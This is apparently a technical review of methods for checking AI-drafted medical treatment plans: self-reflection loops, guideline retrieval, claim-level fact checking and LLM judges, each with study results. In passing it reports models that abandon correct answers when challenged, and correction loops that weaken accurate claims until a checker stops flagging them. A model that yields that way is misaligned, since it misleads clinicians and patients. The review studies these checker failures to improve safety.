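A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open models without built-in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often fix their errors but didn't try to without the prompt. Tsui attributes this to training data, because ordinary examples contain almost no self-corrections, while those written by reasoning models contain many.

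Two results suggest that a model will still miss many of its own errors when its plan is presented as someone else's. Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally, and the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them when they were presented as the user's. Zhan and colleagues put GPT-4o's earlier answer into the user's message and told the model to act as a critical reviewer, but it still approved many wrong answers. Natural errors probably come from missing knowledge or poor judgement more often than planted ones do, and a change of role corrects neither. Having a different model check the plan may help, although two models can make the same errors.

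### A judge built for treatment plans

TheraAgent, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026, applies the loop to treatment plans. The same model, DeepSeek-R1, both generates and checks the plans. The checker, called TheraJudge, scores each plan from 0 to 100 on seven criteria: agreement with medical consensus, completeness, fit to the patient, whether the reasoning supports the measures, harm, accuracy and bias. It also receives three expert-scored cases from the same medical department and can receive passages from a collection of over 600 guidelines and papers.

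The system stores every plan with its score and criticism. For each new draft, it gives the generator the three best-scoring earlier plans. The loop stops after three consecutive scores of 98 or more, or after ten rounds, and returns the best of the last three plans.

The printed instructions call for scores on how much harm, inaccuracy and bias a plan contains, but fail to state whether a high score is good or bad. The scored examples may make this clear, which could be one reason they help.

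Li and colleagues tested the parts of the judge on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of simulated health conversations with physician-written scoring criteria. GPT-4.1 did the grading.

| What the judge had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No judge, one draft only | 41.15 |
| A plain judge | 48.50 |
| The seven criteria | 48.66 |
| Scored examples | 50.62 |
| Guideline passages | 45.98 |
| Criteria and examples | 52.36 |
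| Criteria, examples and guideline passages | 45.96 |

The plain judge was given no outside text, so its gain of about seven points is the study's closest estimate of the effect of reflection alone. Adding criteria and examples raised the score by nearly four more points, but the examples contain expert judgement from outside the model. In the main test on 1,241 conversations, the full gain over DeepSeek-R1 answering once was smaller, at six points (from 42.94 to 48.94).

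Reflection helped here but did almost nothing for GPT-4o on exams. An exam question has one right answer, so a revision helps only if it finds that answer, whereas a plan can improve just by becoming more complete. Li and colleagues attribute TheraAgent's lead in completeness to the loop's repeated addition of missing information. In the main test, completeness rose by 4.4 points and accuracy by 2.9. Adding material is useful if the draft left out a stomach-protecting drug, but it doesn't remove a hallucination.

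Adding guideline passages to the best judge lowered its score by more than six points. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between their guidelines, which come from one region, and the benchmark's cases, which come from around the world. They turned retrieval off for the main test. Their explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a checker given the wrong country's guidelines can perform worse than one given none.

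TheraAgent reportedly beat human physicians 86% of the time, but its win rate on harm control was only 51%. The test used 35 published case reports from four specialties. Licensed physicians with more than four years of experience, recruited by word of mouth, compared the plans without knowing who or what had written them. The human plans came from the case reports, whose writers had no reason to spell out every dose threshold and follow-up test, and Li and colleagues accept that such plans are condensed.

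The 86% is also weak evidence for the second pass, because DeepSeek-R1 did well without the loop too. The judges ranked its plan first in nine cases and the human plan first in three. The relevant comparison is with DeepSeek-R1 alone, which TheraAgent beat in 22 of 35 cases (63%). If the two were equally good and no cases were tied, a result at least that favourable to TheraAgent would occur by chance about once in 11 tries.

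One case shows a meaningful improvement. For a 70-year-old man with lung scarring and emphysema, DeepSeek-R1 prescribed antibiotics although his infection markers were normal, and gave a third of the acetylcysteine dose his physician had chosen. TheraAgent left out the antibiotics and matched the physician's dose. But three rounds took five and a half minutes and cost about ten times as much as a single answer, and ten rounds cost 64 times as much.

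### Rereading the record and rejecting bad revisions

A review loop can also make a plan worse, so *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) adds a final check that can reject the revision. The system answers questions about hospital discharge summaries, such as which treatment a patient received. The model answers, then looks for the most significant error in its answer. If it finds one, the system retrieves the example with the most similar discharge summary from a collection built on past answers by BioMistral-7B, a small medical model. The model then writes a new answer using the example and its own criticism, and checks that answer for errors. If it finds more than before, the system keeps the original.

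Liao and colleagues tried this with five small open models on 962 questions. GPT-4o graded the answers. Medical students also graded 100 of them, and the team adjusted GPT-4o's grades to account for the mistakes it made on those 100.

| Model | Adjusted: one pass | Adjusted: best Med-HEAL result | Unadjusted: one pass | Unadjusted: Med-HEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 53.8% | 50.8% |
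| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 76.9% | 85.9% | 76.9% | 81.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.1% | 94.1% | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6% | 92.8% | 88.7% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3% | 98.0% | 92.4% | 93.4% |

The adjusted gains are statistically significant for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5, but the two sets of results are inconsistent. BioMistral improves in one and gets worse in the other, and the adjustment formula can't turn a fall into a rise. The adjusted figures are each model's best result, so they probably come from different versions of the system and overstate its performance. The adjustment is also unreliable because GPT-4o's rate of passing wrong answers is based on only 13 wrong answers.

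BioMistral did poorly because it couldn't follow the instruction to criticise itself and often produced unrelated medical facts instead. It also had room for only about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words), which a long discharge summary can use up.

Retrieved examples without self-criticism gave little or no gain, and they lowered DeepSeek's unadjusted score by one to two points. This suggests that the criticism is the useful part. But Liao and colleagues didn't test criticism without examples, or the loop without its final test, so how much each part contributes is unknown.

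In Med-HEAL, the model can reread the discharge summary, which contains the answer, at any point, so it isn't reflecting from memory either. The equivalent for a medical plan is checking its statements against the patient's record, which would help with the invented gel but not with co-proxamol.

### Giving the model the guideline before it finishes writing

AMIE retrieves guideline text before it writes the final plan. For each patient, it searches 627 British guideline documents and loads about 256,000 tokens, on average six whole documents. While the search runs, the model writes four draft plans without the guidelines. It then uses the guidelines to merge the drafts into a final plan. AMIE therefore revises its drafts against outside text, but it does not assess the finished plan.

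Palepu and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios played by actors over typed chat, with three visits each. Both AMIE and the physicians had access to the same guidelines. Specialists, who didn't know which plans were AMIE's, judged its treatments in line with the guidelines in 89%, 91% and 93% of cases at the three visits, against 75%, 76% and 81% for the physicians. The physicians worked in Canada and India, so following British guidelines may have put them at a disadvantage. The study didn't test AMIE without the guidelines, so it doesn't show how much of AMIE's lead came from having them.

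A separate test of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines does isolate the effect of outside text. Access to official drug information raised AMIE's accuracy from 52.8% to 73.8% on the easier questions and from 50.6% to 57.9% on the harder ones. These gains are inflated because the team selected questions that Google's Gemini model could answer only with that information. But physicians, whose answers were not used in the selection, gained almost as much (from 46.6% to 67.4% and from 41.5% to 47.8%). Reflection alone changed GPT-4o's exam scores by less than two points in either direction.

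It is still unclear whether guideline text helps more when given to the generator or to the judge. Li and colleagues tested both on their 35 cases. The average score was 89.42 with no guideline text, 90.05 when only the generator received it, 92.73 when only the judge did, and 89.67 when both did. These results favour giving it to the judge, but strangely, giving it to the generator as well removed nearly all of the gain. With so few cases, the differences may be noise. Li and colleagues also don't state who or what gave the scores. If it was TheraJudge, the system was scoring its own output.

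## Checking a plan claim by claim against guideline text

The judge in Li and colleagues' TheraAgent scored a whole plan at once. Claim-level checking instead searches the guidelines separately for each statement, such as a drug dose, and checks the statement against the passages it finds. The most thorough medical test is *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026), in which Vladika, Domres and colleagues in Munich built such a system around GPT-4o.

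### One sentence through the procedure

The Munich system has five steps:

1. GPT-4o answers the question with the help of seven passages from a guideline collection.
2. It splits the answer into the smallest statements that make sense on their own, typically about seven.
3. The system retrieves seven new passages for each statement, and GPT-4o labels the statement true or false.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the false statements and checks them again, for up to three rounds.
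5. It rewrites the whole answer to include the corrected statements.

The draft for the 70-year-old with osteoarthritis of the knee includes the line "Start naproxen tablets, 500 mg twice a day". Step 2 might split this into three statements: she should start naproxen tablets, the dose is 500 mg, and she should take it twice a day.

For the first statement, a good search finds the advice to try creams and gels before tablets in *Visual summary on the management of osteoarthritis*. Her record mentions no gel, so the verdict is "false". GPT-4o rewrites the statement as "start an NSAID gel", which passes in the second round.

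The dose is harder to check because NICE recommends the lowest effective dose for the shortest possible time and gives no number to compare with 500 mg. If the checker approves the dose, step 5 has to combine a gel with a dose meant for tablets. A capable model would probably drop the dose at that step, but the checker would still have missed the error.

This procedure may never catch the missing stomach-protecting drug, because it starts from the statements in the plan. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *MedScore* that methods of this kind can't measure what an answer leaves out.

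### Claims that lose their conditions

Researchers developed FActScore, the best-known method for splitting text into claims, on biographies, where a fact such as "Michael Collins was a pilot" makes sense on its own. Medical advice is often conditional. Huang and colleagues cite a sentence advising that, if some tests are rare, the doctors may recommend a specialist. FActScore split it into separate claims, including that the tests are rare, which was only a condition in the original, and that "they" may recommend a specialist, which omits that condition.

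Huang and colleagues wrote new instructions for splitting medical text into claims and compared the resulting method, MedScore, with two others by hand on three chatbot answers. FActScore produced 75 claims, of which only 14 (18.7%) were valid. MedScore produced 39, of which 28 (71.8%) were valid, though about a tenth still lacked a condition. VeriScore had the highest share of valid claims (90%) but extracted only ten, which would leave most of the advice unchecked. Three answers is a very small sample, but the methods ranked in the same order by number of claims per answer across 300 answers.

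Splitting answers into claims badly also changes the verdicts. Checked against one medical library, the same 300 answers were rated 45% factual when FActScore split them and 63% when MedScore did. The choice of reference mattered even more, since MedScore's claims were rated 93% factual when checked against the doctors' replies on which the chatbot answers were modelled. A statement like "90% of the plan's claims are supported" therefore means little without the splitting method and the reference text.

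One remedy is to split less. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *MedSNIP*, took 276 medical answers containing 5,755 claims that physicians had labelled true or false. Annotators grouped the claims into 2,524 "snippets", which keep together things like a test result and its normal range, or a conclusion and its reasons. The team then measured how well models found the false ones, using a score that combines precision and recall:

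F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Without any outside text, GPT-5.4 scored 0.321 on single claims and 0.431 on snippets, a large improvement, though both scores are low. Llama 3.3 70B, a weaker model, improved only from 0.316 to 0.331, and scored 0.280 or lower when a program rather than a person made the snippets. Checking larger units such as snippets seems to help only if the checker can follow the reasoning in them.

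In the osteoarthritis draft, a snippet could join "the diclofenac gel did not help" to "start naproxen tablets". The checker would then see that the recommendation for tablets depends on the false claim that the gel failed.

### Wrong passages and half-supported claims

Even a well-formed claim can't be checked properly without finding the right passage. When Vladika and colleagues compared ways of tracing each statement to its source, GPT-4o ranked the correct passage first in 75% of cases and among the top three in 91.9%, outperforming a search by numerical similarity. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model choosing from section summaries also located the right part of a guideline more often than searches by shared words or by meaning.

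The right passage may still support only part of a claim. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the fully supported share was 75.6%. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should be told about low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but its quotation mentioned only the aspirin, not the 12 weeks.

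Most of these claims weren't false. Another model searched the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read and found full support for enough of the remaining claims to raise the fully supported share to 85.1%. Some of the gaps still matter, because Claude Opus 5 overstated the strength of a recommendation in 40 of its 645 claims with quotations, much like changing NICE's "consider" to "offer".

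A checker that can only label claims true or false doesn't handle partly supported claims well. Labeling such a claim true leaves the unsupported detail in the plan, while labeling it false triggers a rewrite of advice that may be mostly right.

More searching doesn't necessarily solve this. Iqbal and colleagues let GPT-5.4 search the web and medical abstracts for up to five rounds per snippet, and its F1 on the test set was 0.497, versus 0.491 without searching. Its F1 reached 0.552 only when the model could leave 39% of the snippets unjudged. A curated set of guidelines might work better than the open web, but the team didn't test one.

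### Facts about the patient

No guideline can confirm that the patient is 70 or that her eGFR is 28, so a checker that accepts only guideline text as evidence would mark both claims as unsupported. The Munich system avoids this by also checking claims against the question, which describes the patient.

This works for facts in the record, but the invented diclofenac gel is harder to check because the record neither mentions a gel nor rules one out. A checker that flags only contradictions would miss it, while one that flags every unsupported statement would catch it but also flag many harmless ones.

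Whether a statement is correct can also depend on the patient. Iqbal and colleagues' annotators judged every snippet twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the patient in question, and the two verdicts differed for 124 snippets (4.9%). The overall error rates (13.6% in general, 10.5% for the patient) imply that about 100 of these were wrong in general but right for the patient, as "Avoid ibuprofen" would be for a woman with failing kidneys. Only about two dozen were right in general but wrong for the patient. A checker that ignores the patient would raise false alarms on the first group and miss the errors in the second, which are probably more dangerous.

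### What the Munich study found

Vladika and colleagues tested their system on four sets of questions. They used the first, a validation set on prostate cancer, to choose the instructions and settings. The second, the test set, had 30 new questions on prostate cancer and 30 on breast cancer, all written from the guidelines in the collection. The third came from 40 real patients whose cases had gone to a tumour board, a meeting where specialists from several fields decide on cancer treatment. Other researchers had written the fourth, on neurology.

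| | Validation | Test | Tumour board | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| Statements checked | 428 | 404 | 519 | 474 |
| Recall | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Precision | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Hallucinations caught | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers worsened | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |
| Answers with nothing flagged | 56% | 88.3% | 20% | 81.8% |

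The checker's flags were usually right, but outside the validation set it missed about half of the errors. The 78% recall on the validation set is a poor guide to performance elsewhere because the team adjusted the system on those questions. Adding worked examples to the instructions raised recall on that set from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%. The team accepted the lower precision because the rewriting step can still dismiss false alarms.

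On the tumour-board cases, the percentages correspond to about 34 correct flags, six false alarms and 40 missed errors. Of the 40 answers, 20 improved, three got worse and nine changed without getting better or worse. The checker flagged nothing in the other eight. Vladika and colleagues suggest that the tumour-board answers improved most because the guidelines contained no ready-made answer to such complex cases, which left more to correct.

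The 50% figure warrants some caution because one medically trained team member, working under supervision, rated the tumour-board answers, whereas four blinded physicians rated the test set. Improved answers could also still contain errors, and with a recall of 46%, many probably did.

The results for hallucinations are worse and less certain. There were only about eight hallucinations in the test set and four or five in the tumour-board set, so detecting one more would have changed the percentages a lot. The 80% detection rate in the abstract comes from a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the validation set.

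An earlier preprint, *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025), has somewhat different figures. It counts 80 tumour-board cases, with the same 519 statements, and reports that 40% of answers improved and 6% got worse. On the test set, 12% improved and 2% got worse. The preprint also gives a balanced accuracy of 91% for the tumour-board set. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity (the share of sound statements that the checker leaves alone), but the preprint's recall of 44% and specificity of 100% average to 72%, the figure in the journal version.

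Whether the loop is worth running depends on the model. On the validation set, MedGemma improved 30% of its answers and worsened 6%. Qwen 3 32B improved 18% and worsened 16%, while OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model, worsened more answers (10%) than it improved (4%).

The system links each statement to a guideline passage that a doctor can read, whatever its verdict on that statement. Vladika and colleagues cite a separate randomised trial in which such links raised clinicians' trust.

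### The AMEGA guideline benchmark

The Munich team also ran an automated test, AMEGA (Autonomous Medical Evaluation for Guideline Adherence). It has 20 patient cases from 20 areas of medicine, with 135 questions and 1,337 criteria that a good answer should meet. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the checker had the relevant guidelines for each case.

Claim-level checking raised the scores of all 16 models tested, but usually by only a few points. The team compared it with self-refine, a form of self-reflection that works on the whole answer. These are five of the eight models in that comparison:

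| Model | First answer | After claim-level checking | After self-refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.4 | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0 | 17.6 | 17.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.3 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 21.8 | 24.2 | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20.2 | 24.6 | 21.0 |

Self-refine did significantly better than claim-level checking with GPT-4o, but significantly worse with MedGemma and the small Llama model. There was no real difference with the Gemini models. One likely reason is that AMEGA rewards answers for covering the expected points, which favours additions like those self-reflection made in TheraAgent, whereas claim-level checking mainly corrects what is already there. Small models probably make more false statements, so they gain more from correction.

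The scores may not measure medical quality well. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, scored below a Llama model small enough to run on a phone. Vladika and colleagues suggest that their prompts suited OpenAI's models better.

Checklists of this kind can also miss serious errors. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, planted clinical errors in answers to three other medical benchmarks, and the score often stayed the same. In one example, multiplying a dose by a hundred made no noticeable difference to the score. If no criterion mentions the dose, correcting it doesn't raise the score either, so AMEGA may underrate claim-level checking. Similarly, on the Munich validation set, GPT-4.1 gave GPT-4o's answers the same correctness score (66%) before and after checking, although the human rater found that a fifth of them had improved.

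The whole procedure uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the first answer. When claim-level checking is used to train a model, many answers to the same question share the same claims. The system in *Baichuan-M3* (2026) therefore stores each verdict and reuses it, which cuts searches by about 85%. A clinic that checks one plan per patient would probably save less.

### A checklist for the whole record

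MedCheckLLM reverses the procedure by starting from the guideline, which lets it detect omissions. In *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM*, Schubert, Soyka and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which a language model reads the diagnosis in a medical report and suggests a guideline, but a human expert makes the final choice. An ordinary program fetches the guideline text, and the model turns it into a checklist if it isn't one already. The model then compares the report with each item, and a human expert reviews the result.

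A NICE checklist for osteoarthritis would include the item "If the patient takes an oral NSAID, has the doctor offered a stomach-protecting drug?", and the draft would fail it.

The tests were small and concerned diagnosis rather than treatment. On 17 simulated reports about headaches, GPT-4 judged 67 of 77 checklist items correctly (87%) and Claude 3 judged 62 of 74 (84%). On physician-written reports covering four other neurological diagnoses, the system judged 24 of 31 items correctly (77%), ranging from 7 of 7 for a stroke to 6 of 10 for a brain haemorrhage. The headache guideline was already a list of criteria, but the model had to make its own checklists for the other four diagnoses, and its haemorrhage checklist was the least detailed.

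Leaving the choice of guideline to a human was sensible, because GPT-4 suggested an existing guideline for only 12 of the 17 headache reports, and Claude 3 for only 10.

### A fact database with a statistical detector

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, combined two checks in a system called CHECK. In the first, a language model decides separately whether a database supports a statement and whether the database contradicts it. If it does neither, the result is a "coverage gap", a verdict the Munich system lacks.

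The second check uses several language models instead of a database. Each model calculates how probable it finds every word of the answer. The models tend to be uncertain or to disagree when an answer contains a hallucination, and a classifier learns to recognise this pattern. This check can't catch an error to which all the models assign high probability, such as outdated advice on paracetamol, but an up-to-date database could. When the two checks disagree, CHECK sends the statement to a human.

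In the main test, Llama 3.3 70B answered 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials. It hallucinated in 31% of answers when it had only the trial's title, and in 0.3% when it had a prepared summary of the trial. The abstract credits CHECK with this drop, but CHECK's corrections didn't cause it. Because the judge compared the answers with a database of those same summaries, the result mostly shows that a model rarely contradicts a text it has just been given.

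The statistical detector has better evidence. Given one hallucinated and one factual answer about the trials, it would rate the hallucinated one as more suspicious about 95% of the time. It also did well on medical definitions, exam questions and simulated health conversations. In the conversations, where GPT-4o had planted the hallucinations, the detector was right 98.4% of the time. However, simply asking GPT-4o five times whether the answer contained a hallucination and taking the most common reply was right 96.2% of the time. None of these tests compared a treatment plan with a guideline.

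### Checking against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network, in which the nodes are medical concepts and the links are relations such as "treats". Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, used one with 3.4 million concepts and over 23 million links. Their system, FAITH, has GPT-4o turn an answer into claims with three parts, such as "naproxen – treats – osteoarthritis". It then finds the shortest path between the two concepts in the graph and scores the claim, in simplified form, as:

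score = similarity of relations ÷ path penalty

The similarity measures how close in meaning the claim's relation is to the relations along the path. The penalty grows when the path is longer or runs through very general concepts, because such paths are weaker evidence.

The naproxen claim would probably score well, since the drug does treat osteoarthritis. But a three-part claim can't include the condition "only if a gel has failed". And a link between naproxen and kidney disease wouldn't lower the score, because FAITH uses only the path from naproxen to osteoarthritis.

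Zhou and colleagues tested FAITH mainly on medical question answering, with smaller tests on summaries and single health claims. Twenty British clinicians graded answers to 16 questions, and FAITH's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.696 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.081 for a simple measure of word overlap. When clinicians marked the worst claim in a faulty answer, FAITH identified it with 65% precision and 59% recall.

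FAITH leaves out any claim whose concepts it can't match to the graph. A plan that recommends a very new drug could therefore get a high score based entirely on its other claims.

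## How often the checker is wrong, and what its corrections do

Outside its validation set, 85–100% of the Munich checker's flags were correct. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) built a similar system for heart disease and found that only about half of its flags were correct. They judged all 606 flags by hand and followed the flagged claims through the correction loop, so the study also shows how a checker's mistakes affect the text.

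### A checker for heart guidelines

The team prepared 160 questions about four guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology published between 2021 and 2025. A hundred questions describe a patient from a published case report and ask how the guideline applies. The other 60 ask for facts such as thresholds. GPT-5.4 answered each question in six or seven sentences, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge. It received no guideline text because the team wanted to study the errors it made naturally.

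GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, split each answer into single claims, compared each with five retrieved passages, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. Only refuted claims went back to GPT-5.4 for rewriting, in up to three rounds. In the patient cases, claims about the individual patient counted as unverifiable and passed without a check, so this design would not catch the invented diclofenac gel.

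Masimov and colleagues tried four retrieval set-ups. One kept each table of recommendations as a single passage. The others gave each recommendation its own passage, and two of these searched only the relevant guideline or section. Each set-up ran three times on every question, for a total of 1,920 checked answers.

| Retrieval set-up | Flags | Real hallucinations | Precision | Known errors caught, one run | Known errors caught, three runs |
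|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tables | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71% |
| Single recommendations | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71% |
| Same, right guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 37.9% | 73% |
| Same, right section only | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 41.2% | 80% |

Restricting the search to the right section worked best. But the team already knew which section each question came from, and in a clinic someone or something would have to choose the section.

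### What the 606 flags were

Of the 606 flags, 284 were real hallucinations, where the claim contradicted the guideline. Another 235 were clear checker errors, where the claim agreed with the guideline. In 50 cases, another source supported the claim and the guideline didn't directly contradict it. In the remaining 37, the claim followed a different edition of the guideline.

Counting the 37 edition mismatches as false flags is debatable, because a plan based on a superseded edition deviates from the current guideline. Counting them as correct flags would raise overall precision from 47% to 53%. A practising internist reviewed every claim that the audit marked as a hallucination, but the study describes no such review of the claims counted as checker errors. If the auditor wrongly cleared some claims that the checker had flagged, the checker was more accurate than reported.

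The checker often flagged the same claim several times, so its 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims, of which 59 were real errors. Twenty-five of these errors gave a wrong number, such as a shifted threshold or dose. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Eight gave the wrong grade for a recommendation or its evidence, and six applied a correct statement to the wrong group of patients. The other six cited a part of the guideline for something it didn't contain.

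Most of these errors differ only slightly from the guideline, which helps to explain the false flags. The checker has to detect a change to a single digit or verb, and also determine whether the guideline passage covers the same patients as the claim, because a threshold for a different group looks just like a contradiction.

### How a false flag creates an error

A false flag from the checker wastes time if a doctor reviews it, but in a correction loop it prompts the generator to change something that was right.

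Suppose a plan for the 70-year-old with osteoarthritis includes "offer an NSAID gel for the knee", as NICE advises. If the search returns NICE's advice on other joints, which is worded only as "consider", the checker may flag "offer" as too strong. The generator then writes "consider an NSAID gel", the checker approves it, and the loop ends with a plan that understates NICE's advice on knees.

In the cardiology study, the check-and-rewrite loop made about two correct claims wrong for every five real errors it fixed. The checker wrongly flagged 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guideline. Rewriting made 15 of them wrong and weakened 17 more until the checker no longer flagged them. GPT-5.4 kept 12 unchanged despite the flag, and 18 others were still correct at the end. Of the 59 real errors, the loop fully corrected 38, weakened eight and replaced four with a different error.

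The loop ended with no flags in 85–95% of cases, depending on the set-up. In the final answers, the checker still flagged 76 claims, of which 27 were correct and 49 were errors. Corrections introduced 17 of those 49 errors (35%). The study also reports 44 instances of corrections causing harm, which suggests that the checker accepted many of the new errors.

Even a mild challenge can make a model change a correct answer. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, researchers asked "Are you sure?" after each of 376 questions. Together, ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Grok and Qwen changed 92 answers and ended with four fewer correct. A model is probably more likely to change its answer when a checker flags it, because the flag comes with a reason and an instruction to fix the claim.

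A loop can instead let the model keep a flagged claim. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that extracts symptoms of bowel cancer from clinical notes and labels each as present or absent. Of 367 claims it sent back for correction, 226 kept their original label and 80 changed. Another 59 switched back and forth until the limit of five rounds, and the system referred these to a human. A false flag does less damage in such a loop, provided the model keeps the claims that were correct.

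### Running the checker again

One run of the cardiology checker caught 36–41% of the 59 known errors, while three runs together caught 71–80%. Masimov and colleagues therefore recommend three runs where missing an error would have serious consequences. The extra runs are cheap, at under two cents per checked answer.

These figures are too favourable because the 59 known errors exclude any that every check missed. The finding that the four set-ups together caught all 59 is therefore true by definition.

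The study also appears to have had GPT-5.4 write a new answer for each run. If the second run doesn't flag an error found in the first, the new answer may not contain that error, rather than the checker having missed it. Some of the gain from three runs therefore comes from GPT-5.4 making different mistakes each time, and checking one finished plan three times would probably add less.

Repeated runs also produce false flags. Across all runs and set-ups, only 37% of the distinct flagged claims were real errors. Agreement between set-ups helps somewhat, as 56% of the claims flagged in all four were real errors, compared with 26% of those flagged in just one.

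### Asking a second model

Masimov and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 flagged claims again, with the same instructions and passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real hallucinations but repeated 113 of the 235 checker errors. A system that acted only when both models flagged a claim would have had a precision of 61% instead of 47%, but would have missed 50 more real hallucinations.

The 113 flags may have been repeated because both models misread the passages in the same way, or because the human auditor was wrong. If the auditor was wrong about all 113, the original checker's precision would be 66%. Masimov and colleagues propose re-examining these cases.

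GPT-5.4 had written the answers it judged, so it was not an independent judge. After producing a claim from memory, it may have been more likely to accept that claim when checking it against the passages. The study acknowledges this and notes that all the models it used came from one company.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used models from two companies to audit AI scribes, products that draft notes from recorded consultations. Claude Opus 5 first proposed thousands of possible errors. It and GPT-5.5 then reviewed each one, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so, and a third model settled disagreements. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors (95%), and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

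The panel was precise, but it also appears to have rejected genuine errors. The physician reviewed nine proposed errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine to be genuine. The wording of the instruction had by far the largest effect. A lenient version raised the share of proposals that the panel confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%, while adding GPT-5.5 and the tiebreak to Claude Opus 5 changed the share of notes with a confirmed error by only one percentage point.

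### How many errors get through

Masimov and colleagues conclude that their system reduces hallucinated content "by roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 hallucinations to 32 final answers with a genuine error (1.7% of all answers). This compares a count of claims with a count of answers. If claims are counted both times, the reduction is from 284 to 49, or about sixfold.

The 1.7% also covers only errors that the checker was still flagging at the end. A wrong claim that it accepted from the start doesn't count. To estimate how many there were, the internist judged 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict. The claims came from a random sample of 300 that the checker had labelled supported on the first pass. GPT-5.4 had accepted 289 of those and rejected 11. The internist judged 89 of the 289 and found two wrong, then judged all 11 rejected claims and found three wrong. Weighting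 each group by its size gives:

share of accepted claims that are wrong = (289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 3.2%

The 95% confidence interval for the share of accepted claims that are wrong is 0.7% to 6.7%. An estimated 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims are wrong, with a range of 95 to 963.

The study doesn't define the 14,274 claims. They come to 7.4 per checked answer, and the sample was drawn on the first pass, so they are most likely the claims that the checker accepted on the first pass across all set-ups and runs. That would make them comparable with the 284 caught hallucinations. If they are instead the claims in the final answers, the result hardly changes, because the checker flagged only about 4% of claims. The share of errors caught is then:

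recall = 284 ÷ (284 + 452) = 39%

The range is wide, from 23% to 75%, because the calculation depends on five errors found by one internist. The calculation also leaves out errors in claims labelled unverifiable, which the internist didn't sample.

On these figures, correction reduced the number of wrong claims by about a third, from about 740 to about 500, which leaves about one for every four answers. The harm from correction also looks smaller on this basis, because the 17 errors it introduced are 35% of those still flagged but only about 3% of the estimated total.

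The five missed errors were small deviations, and none was an invented treatment. Two answers put a threshold for a fast heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another upgraded a recommendation to the strongest class. Masimov and colleagues point out that comparing the numbers and recommendation verbs in the claim with those in the passage would have caught four of the five.

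They also suggest sending claims to a human when the two models disagree. This would make good use of the doctor's attention, since 27% of the disputed claims were wrong, compared with 2% of the others. But disputed claims are rare, and by the same weighting about two thirds of the missed errors are in claims that both models accepted.

A stronger checker might catch more. If GPT-5.4 had been the only checker, the study's data roughly imply a recall of about 51% and a precision of about 42%, assuming its 11 rejections, three of them right, are typical of all the accepted claims. The numbers are too small to rank the two models, but they provide no evidence that the stronger one would raise fewer false alarms.

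### A better generator makes the flags less reliable

The cardiology checker wrongly flagged only about 2.3% of sound claims. Its precision was low mainly because about 95% of the claims were sound.

As an illustration, suppose that a better generator made a fifth as many errors, and that the same checker caught the same share of them and wrongly flagged the same share of sound claims:

| | Cardiology study | A fifth of the errors |
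|---|---|---|
| All claims | 14,880 | 14,880 |
| Wrong claims | 736 | 147 |
| Correct flags | 284 | 57 |
| False flags | 322 | 335 |
| Precision | 47% | 14% |

Six out of seven flags would then be false, counting the conflicts between sources and between editions as false flags. The result doesn't depend on the uncertain estimate of missed errors, because a fifth of 284 is 57 whatever the recall. It may be optimistic, since a better generator's remaining errors are probably harder to catch. To keep precision at 50%, the checker could wrongly flag at most 0.4% of sound claims.

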